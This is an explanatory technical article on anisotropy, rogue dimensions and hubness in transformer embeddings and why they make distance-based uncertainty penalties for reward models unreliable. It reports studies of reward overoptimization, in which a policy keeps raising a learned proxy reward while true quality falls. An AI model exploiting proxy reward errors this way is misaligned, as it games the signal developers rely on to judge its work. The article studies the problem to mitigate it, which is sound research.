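# How anisotropy, rogue dimensions and hubness distort distances in transformer embeddings

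## Using distance between embeddings to judge a learned reward

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, turn each text into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many methods use the distance between two embeddings to measure how much the texts differ. Transformer embeddings have three geometric defects that make these distances unreliable. Anisotropy is an uneven use of directions; for instance, all the vectors may point in roughly the same direction. Rogue dimensions are single coordinates so large or so variable that they outweigh the others. Hubness is the tendency of a few points to be among the nearest neighbors of very many others. These defects matter for AI safety because one proposal for training language models is to trust a learned reward less when the response lies far from familiar ones.

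### From a response to a score

A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to give a response a single score. It reads a prompt and a response as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of internal values, the hidden state, at each token in each layer. The final-layer hidden state at the last token usually serves as the embedding h of the whole text. One linear step then produces the reward:

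r = w·h + b

The vector w holds one learned weight per coordinate of h, the dot means "multiply matching coordinates and add up the products", and b is a constant.

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response a person preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which is usually assumed, the first response is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' rewards. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the probability depends only on r₁ − r₂, the constant b cancels, as would any amount that depends only on the prompt.

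Developers then optimize the score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model, called the policy, generates n responses and developers keep the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Both procedures select good responses as well as responses whose score is too high by mistake. Overoptimization, or reward hacking, occurs when the learned reward keeps rising but true quality no longer improves.

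In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a reward model in place of people. This model, with 6 billion parameters, supplied the "gold" reward, which they treated as the truth, and labeled 100,000 comparisons for training and testing smaller proxy models. As the policy was pushed toward a higher proxy reward, the gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed √K(α − β√K), where α and β are fitted constants and K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. The gold reward peaks at √K = α/(2β), and at twice that value the selected responses are no better than an average response from the original policy.

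The pattern also occurs with rewards that aren't computed from embeddings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical questions using rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They derived, and largely confirmed, that the achievable gain grows like the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence. Going from their smallest dataset (600 comparisons) to their largest (300,000) multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent. When optimization pushes K well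 past log M, the extra divergence comes from exploiting the proxy's errors.

### The penalized reward

Why the errors appear where they do is mostly a matter of distribution shift. A reward model can fit its preference data well and still fail on the responses that an optimized policy writes, because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, good predictions under one distribution guarantee nothing under another. An obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward where the model is on unfamiliar ground:

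r̃ = r − λu

Here u is a number assigned to each response, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. u is meant to be large exactly where r is unreliable. Suppose one response has r = 3 and u = 2, and another has r = 2 and u = 0.5. The first ranks higher with λ = 0, but with λ = 1 the second does, because its penalized reward is 1.5 and the first's is 1. Only differences in u can change a ranking, so if u is nearly equal for all candidates, r determines the choice, however large u is.

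A common choice for u is the variance of the scores from several reward models. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that subtracting a multiple of this variance is justified if the uncertainty about the reward is Gaussian. A worst-case argument then gives r̃ = mean − variance/(2β), where β here is the weight on a separate penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. They add that the variance helps only if it tracks the model's real uncertainty. A distance between embeddings is not a variance of the reward, so this derivation doesn't give a value of λ for it.

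Distance takes little extra compute, because it needs only one reward model, which has already computed h. The case for using it comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that pretraining on huge amounts of text makes h generally useful, whereas w is learned only from the preference data. This means w is untested on embeddings unlike those in the preference data. (They use the same vectors to compute a confidence bound on the reward, which is a related but different calculation.) *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a distance in hidden-state space for best-of-n sampling. A small network learns to predict a hidden state of the reward model, and u is the squared distance between the predicted and actual hidden states.

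None of these choices of u has been shown to be best. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian version of the linear head, and found that no method was consistently best across models and datasets.

### Distance scores

We measure distances from a reference set of embeddings h₁, …, hₙ that count as familiar, each with d coordinates. Their mean μ is the coordinate-by-coordinate average. Their covariance Σ is a d × d matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries measure how strongly two coordinates vary together.

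The covariance matrix Σ has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the data's coordinates along any two of them have zero covariance. The eigenvalue ℓⱼ is the variance along the jth eigenvector. The trace of Σ, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, equals both the sum of the eigenvalues and the average squared distance of the reference embeddings from their mean.

The simplest score is the Euclidean distance to the mean, the ordinary straight-line length:

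‖h − μ‖ = √(Σⱼ (hⱼ − μⱼ)²)

(Here Σⱼ is a sum over coordinates, not the covariance.) The average of its square is the trace, so a few directions with large eigenvalues can account for most of that average.

Cosine distance to the mean ignores length and compares directions only:

1 − h·μ / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖)

The cosine distance between h and μ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Unlike Euclidean distance, it depends on where the origin is.

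Both scores reduce the reference set to one central point. The distance to the k-th nearest reference point keeps all of them:

‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

where h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest member of the reference set to h. A response then counts as near if it sits beside any sufficiently populated cluster, even one far from the mean. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied this score to image classifiers after dividing every embedding by its length.

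The Mahalanobis distance goes back to the mean but measures each direction in units of the reference set's own spread. Its square is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

D² is the sum, over the eigenvectors, of the squared displacement of h from μ along each one divided by its eigenvalue ℓⱼ. Many papers call D² itself the Mahalanobis distance, which does not affect rankings. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the score to the internal features of neural classifiers, with a separate mean for each class. Reward models have no classes, but *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a single mean and covariance for all the data do almost as well.

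Gaussian log density is the same measurement in another form. Fit a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the reference set, and the log of its density at h is

log p(h) = −½D² − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π

The last two terms, where det Σ is the product of the eigenvalues, are the same for every h. Ranking responses from lowest to highest density therefore gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest Mahalanobis distance, as Ren, Luo and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022). This equivalence follows from algebra and holds for any data, but interpreting p(h) as a real probability density requires the embeddings to be roughly Gaussian. The embeddings that Sun and colleagues tested failed a normality test.

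A two-coordinate example shows how much the scores can differ. Let the reference set have mean (20, 0), variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and no covariance. Response A is at (35, 0) and response B is at (20, 5).

| Score | Response A | Response B | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to the mean | 15 | 5 | A |
| Cosine distance to the mean | 0 | 0.03 | B |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.25 | 25 | B |

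The fitted Gaussian is about 87,000 times denser at A than at B, although A is three times as far from the mean as B in Euclidean distance.

### Detection metrics and the energy score

Researchers usually test such scores on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike those a model was trained on. They often report two metrics. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher distance than a random familiar one, so 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower values are better.

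Results depend heavily on which unfamiliar data the method is tested on. Ren and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distances on the input embeddings of a summarizer fine-tuned on BBC articles. The distances separated chat dialogues from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.995, but news from CNN and the Daily Mail with an AUROC of only 0.651. For an image classifier, Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbors did better on average, with an FPR95 of about 29% against 38% for Mahalanobis distance. On pictures of house numbers, however, Mahalanobis distance did much better, with 9% against 28%.

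An early study of OOD detection for reward models avoided distances altogether. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, gave practical reasons: a user may see only the model's output and not its hidden states, and developers do not always release or even disclose the training data, which leaves no reference set. They borrowed the energy score from image classification instead. For a prompt with two responses it is

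S = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

and a high value signals an unfamiliar input. On summaries translated from English into French, Spanish and German it reached an AUROC of 0.73, with an FPR95 of 71%. When only the prompts were in a foreign language the AUROC was 0.63.

The energy score fits reward models less well than it fits classifiers. A classifier's output for a class rises as an image comes to resemble that class, whereas a reward rises with apparent quality. S falls whenever either reward rises, so a response with a wrongly inflated reward looks more familiar and is penalized less, when a penalty against overoptimization should penalize it more. The practical obstacles to using distances have also shrunk, at least in research, where *RewardUQ* works with openly released reward models and public preference datasets of up to about 273,000 pairs. The obstacles remain for anyone who buys scores from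 a closed model.

### Far, unfamiliar or wrong

The penalized reward conflates three questions about a response: whether its embedding is far from the reference set, whether the response is unlike the training data, and whether its reward is wrong. A distance score measures only how far the embedding is from the reference set, so the other two answers must be inferred from it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes using distance in embedding space to judge whether an input is unfamiliar. Training does not push a network to learn features its task doesn't require, so unfamiliar inputs can land among familiar ones. A classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks placed dogs among the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. In larger classifiers, keeping only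 the directions that best distinguished a given out-of-distribution dataset raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one dataset could worsen detection on another. All of this evidence comes from images. The argument applies to a reward model to the extent that preference training also keeps some distinctions between texts and neglects others.

A reward model can still judge unfamiliar text correctly. In the experiment by LeVine and colleagues, the reward model chose the preferred summary 72.3% of the time in English and 65.7% of the time when only the summaries were translated. Ren and colleagues compared human ratings of summaries with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that subtracts the distance to a broad background set. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they agree. With several datasets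 pooled, the summary's distance tracked quality fairly well (τ = 0.385), but within the familiar BBC data alone τ was only 0.053. The BBC result is more worrying for best-of-n, because there all the candidates answer one prompt and come from one policy.

The gap has a simple algebraic explanation. Suppose the true reward is w*·h plus a constant, for some ideal weights w*. The error is then (w − w*)·h plus a constant. Moving h at right angles to w − w* adds distance without adding error, while a short step along w − w* adds a lot of error. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with three training settings in which cosine distance to the mean fell slightly, from about 0.175 to 0.163, as the measure of reward hacking rose, though three points are weak evidence of a trend.

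Anisotropy, rogue dimensions and hubness distort the distance itself, before anything is inferred from it. If one coordinate supplies most of a Euclidean distance, u mainly measures differences in that coordinate, and raising λ only gives them more weight. Correcting the geometry can give "far" a definite meaning, but it doesn't by itself show that far responses are unfamiliar or that their rewards are wrong.

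## Anisotropy: embeddings that share a direction

Two responses can have a cosine similarity near 1 only because the same network produced both embeddings. Researchers use "anisotropy" to mean either that nearly all embeddings share a direction or that their variance is concentrated in a few directions. These two properties affect distance scores differently.

### The mean cosine of random pairs

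The usual measure of anisotropy comes from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). It is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of words sampled at random from different sentences. If the vectors pointed in all directions equally, the average would be 0. The closer it is to 1, the narrower the cone that contains them.

Ethayarajh needed this number as a baseline for measuring how much a word's vector changes with its context. If two occurrences of "dog" have a cosine of 0.95, context hardly matters when random words average 0, but when random words average 0.99, the two occurrences are less alike than random words are on average. The models were BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers with 12 layers each, and ELMo, a recurrent network with two layers. The sentences came from a series of sentence-similarity tasks. The analysis included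 only words that appeared in at least five different contexts, and each baseline used 1,000 sampled word vectors.

In GPT-2, the mean cosine was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. It generally rose with depth in BERT and ELMo too, although BERT's next-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. The only layer that wasn't anisotropic was ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters and ignores the context. Ethayarajh concluded that high anisotropy is inherent to representing words in context, or at least a by-product of it.

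These numbers are dated, and they describe single words, whereas a reward model's embedding is the state at the last token of a whole text. Even for BERT, they don't carry over well from one study to another. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) found a mean cosine slightly above 0.2 for BERT on physics texts, while *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives about 0.99 for BERT models. Differences in the layer, the texts and the way of turning a text into one vector presumably explain the gap.

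### Off-center means and unequal variances

A short derivation shows what the mean cosine responds to. Write an embedding as x = μ + ε, where μ is the mean and ε is a random deviation with average zero and covariance Σ. A second, independent embedding is y = μ + ε′. Their dot product is

x·y = ‖μ‖² + μ·ε + μ·ε′ + ε·ε′

The last three terms average to zero, so the average dot product is ‖μ‖². The same expansion gives an average squared length of ‖μ‖² + tr Σ, where tr Σ is the total variance. If the lengths don't vary much, dividing one by the other gives

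mean cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

This formula depends only on the sum of the variances, so it doesn't matter whether they are equal or one direction holds nearly all the variance. If the mean cosine is 0.5, the squared length of the mean embedding equals the total variance. At 0.6, the value in GPT-2's middle layers, the squared length is 1.5 times the total variance, and at 0.99 it is 99 times. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports a related ratio, the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of the embeddings. When all embeddings have the same length, the square of this ratio is the mean cosine.

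The approximation gets worse when lengths vary. For Gaussian data with mean (20, 0) and variances 100 and 1, the formula gives 400/501, or about 0.80, but the true mean cosine is about 0.90, because the lengths range from almost 0 to about 40. For any data, the mean cosine of independent pairs exactly equals the squared length of the average vector after each vector is scaled to length 1, because a cosine is the dot product of two vectors scaled this way.

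If centered data lie along one line, with half the points on each side of the origin, then half of all pairs have cosine +1 and half have cosine −1. The mean cosine is therefore 0, the same as for perfectly uniform directions. With a little noise around the line, nearly every pair still has a cosine close to +1 or −1, and the mean stays near 0. The mean squared cosine distinguishes the two distributions, since it is near 1 for the line and only 1/d for uniform directions in d dimensions.

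Conversely, the mean cosine can be close to 1 even when the variances are equal. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) took a ten-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances and moved its mean from 0 to 20 in every coordinate. By the formula, the mean cosine rose from 0 to 4000/4010, or 0.998, although the shape of the cloud didn't change. They define isotropy as a covariance matrix proportional to the identity matrix, and by that definition the mean cosine doesn't measure isotropy. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. An off-center mean and unequal variances both matter for distance scores, so it helps to name them separately.

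### Measures of unequal variance

The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues ℓⱼ of the covariance matrix into an effective number of directions:

PR = (Σⱼ ℓⱼ)² / Σⱼ ℓⱼ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR = k. If there are two eigenvalues, 100 and 1, PR is 1.02, so the data vary almost entirely along one direction.

IsoScore, the measure that Rudman and colleagues propose, looks more complicated. It rotates the data onto the eigenvectors, lists the variances, rescales that list to length √d, measures its distance from a list of ones, and converts the distance into a score from 0 to 1. The algebra collapses, however, to

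IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

So the two measures give the same information, one as a count of directions and the other roughly as the fraction of the space in use. Neither depends on the mean. Many papers instead count the eigenvectors needed to account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 98 percent.

| Data in 10 dimensions | Mean cosine | Participation ratio | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
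| Round cloud centered on the origin | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| The same cloud with its mean at (20, …, 20) | 0.998 | 10 | 1 |
| Centered line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Line far from the origin, perpendicular to its mean | near 1 | 1 | 0 |

When Rudman and colleagues applied IsoScore to GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, every model scored below 0.18, and deeper layers did not score significantly lower than early ones. The rise in anisotropy with depth that Ethayarajh found therefore probably reflects a change in the mean relative to the spread rather than a loss of usable directions. GPT-2's mean was far from the origin, with coordinates ranging from −32 to 198.

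They also found lower mean cosines than earlier papers and suspected that sampling noise caused the difference, because those papers used as few as 1,000 pairs. Noise can't explain a large gap, since the average of 1,000 independent cosines has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

### Current decoder models

Decoders, the transformers that generate text one token at a time, are the usual starting point for reward models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) is the widest recent survey of them, covering 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers ran parallel sentences in ten languages through the models and averaged the cosine over 5,000 random pairs of hidden states in each layer. At mid-depth, the mean cosine exceeded 0.85 in all 21 models,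 apart from a dip to 0.57 inside XGLM-4.5B.

Their component counts show that either of the two properties can occur without the other. The values below are from one layer of each model, usually the one where their measure of mixing between languages peaked.

| Model | Mean cosine | Components for 98% of variance | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 2,048 |
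| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 2,048 |

Mean cosine alone can't distinguish OPT-6.7B from Qwen3-8B. Both models have the same value, but OPT's variance is spread over thousands of directions, while almost all of Qwen's lies in two. Two is the lowest count the method allows, so the true number could be one.

The final layers matter most for reward models, but the results there are less consistent. Holmström and colleagues saw similarity drop sharply in the last two layers of four of the five families, but *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that it rose again toward the end in most of the Llama models it tested.

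Larger models may be less anisotropic. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, measured cosine similarities between tokens in the same passage. In the smallest GPT-2, the cosines collapsed almost entirely to 1 in deep layers, while those in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B stayed moderate. To rule out other differences between models, they trained four small GPT-2-like networks that differed only in the width of one component, and the embeddings of the wider networks again condensed less. But size doesn't reliably prevent anisotropy, as the 0.99 for Qwen3-8B shows.

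None of these measurements is from a reward model, and further training can change the geometry. Holmström and colleagues found that instruction tuning cut BLOOM-560M's component count from 20 to 2. Preference training does not directly penalize an off-center mean, because adding the same vector c to every embedding adds w·c to every reward, and w·c cancels just as the constant b does.

### The dispute over causes

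The oldest explanation is about the vectors that a language model stores for the words in its vocabulary, and applies only indirectly to the hidden states. To predict the next word, the model takes the dot product of its hidden state h with each word's vector and converts the results into probabilities. A training step moves the correct word's vector toward h and moves the vector of every other word i away from h by an amount proportional to pᵢh, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave that word. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its updates push it away from hidden states. Gao, He and colleagues (2019) argued in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that this drives rare words into the same narrow region. Rare words make up most of the vocabulary, and in their translation data over 90 percent of words had a frequency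 below 1 in 10,000.

Gao and colleagues proved a result for the extreme case of a word that never appears. If some direction v has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling however far the word's vector moves along v. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region containing them all, excludes the origin, which means that the hidden states all lie to one side of it. The theorem shows how off-center hidden states make word vectors cluster, but it doesn't explain why the hidden states are off center. They attribute this to layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each hidden state and then adds a learned offset, which they argue makes the condition very likely to hold.

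Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, traced the anisotropy of word vectors to one part of the gradient for rare words, and suppressing that part improved the text their models generated. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes it to the optimizer. In each training step, the push on the wrong words and the pull on the right one add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average word vector where it is. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each word's update using that word's gradient history, so the updates no longer cancel and the average drifts.

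Rare words don't seem to be the only cause of anisotropy. If they were, models that read characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic, but Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found that the models working purely with characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic. Speech transformers averaged at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which don't use attention, were close to isotropic.

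Their alternative explanation is self-attention, in which each token collects information from other tokens. The network computes two vectors from each hidden state, a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much information passes between them. Attention needs large dot products to focus on a few tokens, and an offset shared by queries and keys helps produce them. Godey and colleagues added a common vector of increasing length to the inputs of an untrained transformer block. The outputs always had a slightly higher mean cosine than the inputs, and attention became more concentrated as the common vector grew. In saved checkpoints from BERT training, the average query and the average key drifted along a shared axis while attention became more concentrated. These results are decent evidence that transformers tend toward anisotropy, but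 weaker evidence that it is inherent to them, since two of the vision transformers they tested, MiT and ViT, had low mean cosines.

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) replied that the large models in Pythia, a family of open language models, have isotropic embeddings. They found that training had tuned the final layer normalization to make the embeddings isotropic. These models refute the claim that all transformers are anisotropic, but attention may still tend toward anisotropy, since the final normalization could be undoing what earlier layers produced.

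The effect also occurs in models without attention. *Lost in State Space* examined Mamba, a language model that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. Across ten unrelated sentences, the final states had a mean cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over all tokens gave 0.453, so even within one model the result depends on which vector represents the text.

Training may not be the cause of anisotropy in hidden states either. Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Cosines rose most strongly from layer to layer before any training, and this trend weakened and finally reversed as training went on. That is hard to reconcile with rare-word gradients being the main cause, though the finding concerns the trend across layers, not the level in any one layer.

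Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, try to explain unequal variances instead. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less between training checkpoints than those of rare tokens (movement had a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency). The effect was much weaker or absent in EuroBERT, whose developers balanced the training data across languages. Bernas and colleagues argue that the restricted movement of frequent tokens hides the curvature of the space in which embeddings lie, and that training then amplifies a few nearly flat directions.

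Much of the dispute arises because researchers are explaining different things that they all call anisotropy. Rare words and the optimizer are plausible causes of clustered word vectors, and attention is a plausible cause of off-center hidden states. Neither account does much to explain why Qwen3-8B's variance is concentrated in two directions while OPT-6.7B's isn't.

### Local isotropy and the case that anisotropy is harmless

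A cloud of points can be anisotropic even when each cluster in it is isotropic. For example, two round clusters in ten dimensions, each with variance 1 in every direction, both have an IsoScore of 1. If their centers lie 10 units apart, the combined cloud has variance 26 along the line between the centers and still has variance 1 in the other nine directions. Its participation ratio is 1.8 and its IsoScore is 0.09, entirely because the clusters are separated.

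Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found a similar structure in real transformers, where the space breaks into clusters and curved surfaces that are locally more isotropic than the whole. A low mean cosine after subtracting each cluster's mean isn't enough to show local isotropy, because centering lowers the mean cosine however much the variance differs between directions. If local isotropy holds, it matters more for the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor, which depends on a point's surroundings, than for scores that use a single mean for all points.

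It might also explain why making embeddings isotropic often helps so little. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) tested several methods for doing this in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy is incompatible with clusters, and so works against linear classifiers, which need the classes to be separated. According to Holmström and colleagues, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found in *Is anisotropy truly harmful?* that anisotropy has limited impact on how well sentence embeddings can be clustered.

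Measurements on newer models give similar results. In Holmström and colleagues' survey, the two model families that transferred best between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic by both measures. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that isotropy stayed within a narrow range regardless of how well a model performed.

However, Liu and colleagues trained small models from scratch with an added loss term that spreads embeddings apart, and these models scored 1.17 points higher on average over ten language tasks. The added term changes more than the geometry, so the gain may have other causes.

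These results concern how well a network performs, but a network can perform well even when its embeddings are awkward to compare. Its later layers can learn to ignore a large shared offset, which cosine similarity always includes. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders. The best alternative to cosine improved rank correlation with the reference labels by only 0.001 on the ten encoders with well-spread variance, but by 0.055 on the nine with concentrated variance. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's lost performance. The best predictor of the gap was the share of variance in a single coordinate, which suggests that the harm comes mainly from unequal variances.

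### Effects on distance scores

An off-center mean squeezes cosine distances into a narrow range. Take three embeddings at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The cosine distance from the first to the second is 1, and from the first to the third it is 2. Add (0, 0, 10) to all three, and the distances become 0.0099 and 0.0198. In general, when the mean is long compared with the deviations,

cosine distance ≈ ‖ε⊥ − ε′⊥‖² / (2‖μ‖²)

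where ε⊥ is the part of a deviation at right angles to μ.

In the example the squeeze preserves the order, so a ranking by distance alone would not change, but a distance penalty also depends on the size of the distances. By the earlier formula, the typical embedding is at a cosine distance of about 0.005 from the mean in a model with a mean cosine of 0.99, and about 0.29 in a model with a mean cosine of 0.5. A penalty strength λ chosen for one of these models would be wrong for the other by a factor of almost 60. Rounding can also erase small differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the representable values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a range of 0.02 contains only about five steps.

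The order does change when embeddings differ along the mean. Adding (10, 0, 0) to the original three points instead turns the first into (11, 0, 0) and the third into (9, 0, 0). These point in the same direction, so the pair that was farthest apart now has cosine distance 0.

How often this matters in practice is uncertain. When Holmström and colleagues subtracted the mean before searching for each token's five nearest neighbors by cosine, their index of how much the neighbors mix languages, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.003 on average. Individual neighbors can change without affecting the index, but a large change in the neighbors would probably have affected it.

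An off-center mean does not change Euclidean distances, because (μ + ε) − (μ + ε′) = ε − ε′. The first and third points above are 2 apart before and after either shift. Unequal variances do affect Euclidean distances, because each eigenvector contributes to the average squared distance between embeddings in proportion to its eigenvalue, as with the distance to the mean.

In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, two directions supply at least 98 percent of the average squared distance. Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the language of a sentence. Classifiers using only those two directions did no better than chance, while classifiers using all the remaining directions were right 96 to 99 percent of the time. A Euclidean score on such embeddings could easily rate a French translation as familiar to a model trained only on English preferences, even though the language can be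 identified almost perfectly from the hidden state.

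## Rogue dimensions: a few coordinates that dominate similarity

One to three rogue dimensions, also called outlier dimensions, often produce nearly all of the mean cosine similarity that researchers report as anisotropy. A coordinate with a large mean distorts cosine similarity, while one with a large variance distorts both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.

### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

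Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(x, y) = Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. These averages add up to the mean cosine, so each coordinate's share of it can be calculated. They studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and XLNet, all with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. If every coordinate contributed equally, each would account for 0.13 percent of the mean cosine.

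A coordinate can contribute a large share of the similarity without determining which pairs look similar, because a constant coordinate could raise all the cosines together. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates account for.

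| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share of top coordinate | Share of next two | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 20.9% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.5% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 1.0% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 28.2% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
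| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, removing one of the 768 coordinates almost completely changes which pairs are similar. GPT-2's last layer has three rogue dimensions, and removing only the largest has little effect. Removing the top coordinate also barely changes similarities in Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word a single fixed vector, where r² stays at 0.998 and 0.987. The published r² values for removing five coordinates are identical to those for removing three in every layer of every transformer. That may be a copying error, so the effect of removing a fourth and fifth coordinate is unclear.

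With the top five coordinates removed, the mean cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy, in the sense of a high mean cosine, comes from a few coordinates and isn't a property of the whole space.

The value of the highest-variance coordinate often depended on whether the token was a period or came first in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens in the first position had a mean cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other, regardless of the word, while tokens in other positions averaged 0.62.

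### A large mean and a large variance

XLNet's last layer is the clearest case. Its top coordinate has a mean of 180, while the other 767 have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of 0.77. When the top coordinate equals 180, it contributes 180² = 32,400 to the embedding's squared length and the other 767 together contribute about 460, so the top coordinate supplies 98.6 percent of the total.

Suppose this coordinate were exactly 180 for every token. It would add 32,400 to every dot product but wouldn't change Euclidean distances. Two embeddings whose other coordinates were perpendicular would have a cosine of 0.986, and two whose other coordinates pointed in opposite directions would have a cosine of 0.972. Cosines that would otherwise range from −1 to 1 would all fall between 0.972 and 1.

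If the coordinate varies, it affects both measures. In the table below, the other 767 coordinates always have a squared length of 460.

| Top coordinate in the two embeddings | Other 767 coordinates | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 and 180 | Perpendicular | 0.986 | 30 |
| 180 and 180 | Opposite | 0.972 | 43 |
| 180 and 10 | Identical | 0.53 | 170 |

The last pair is the farthest apart by either measure, although its embeddings agree in 767 of 768 coordinates. Any difference greater than 43 in the top coordinate outweighs the largest possible difference across all the others combined.

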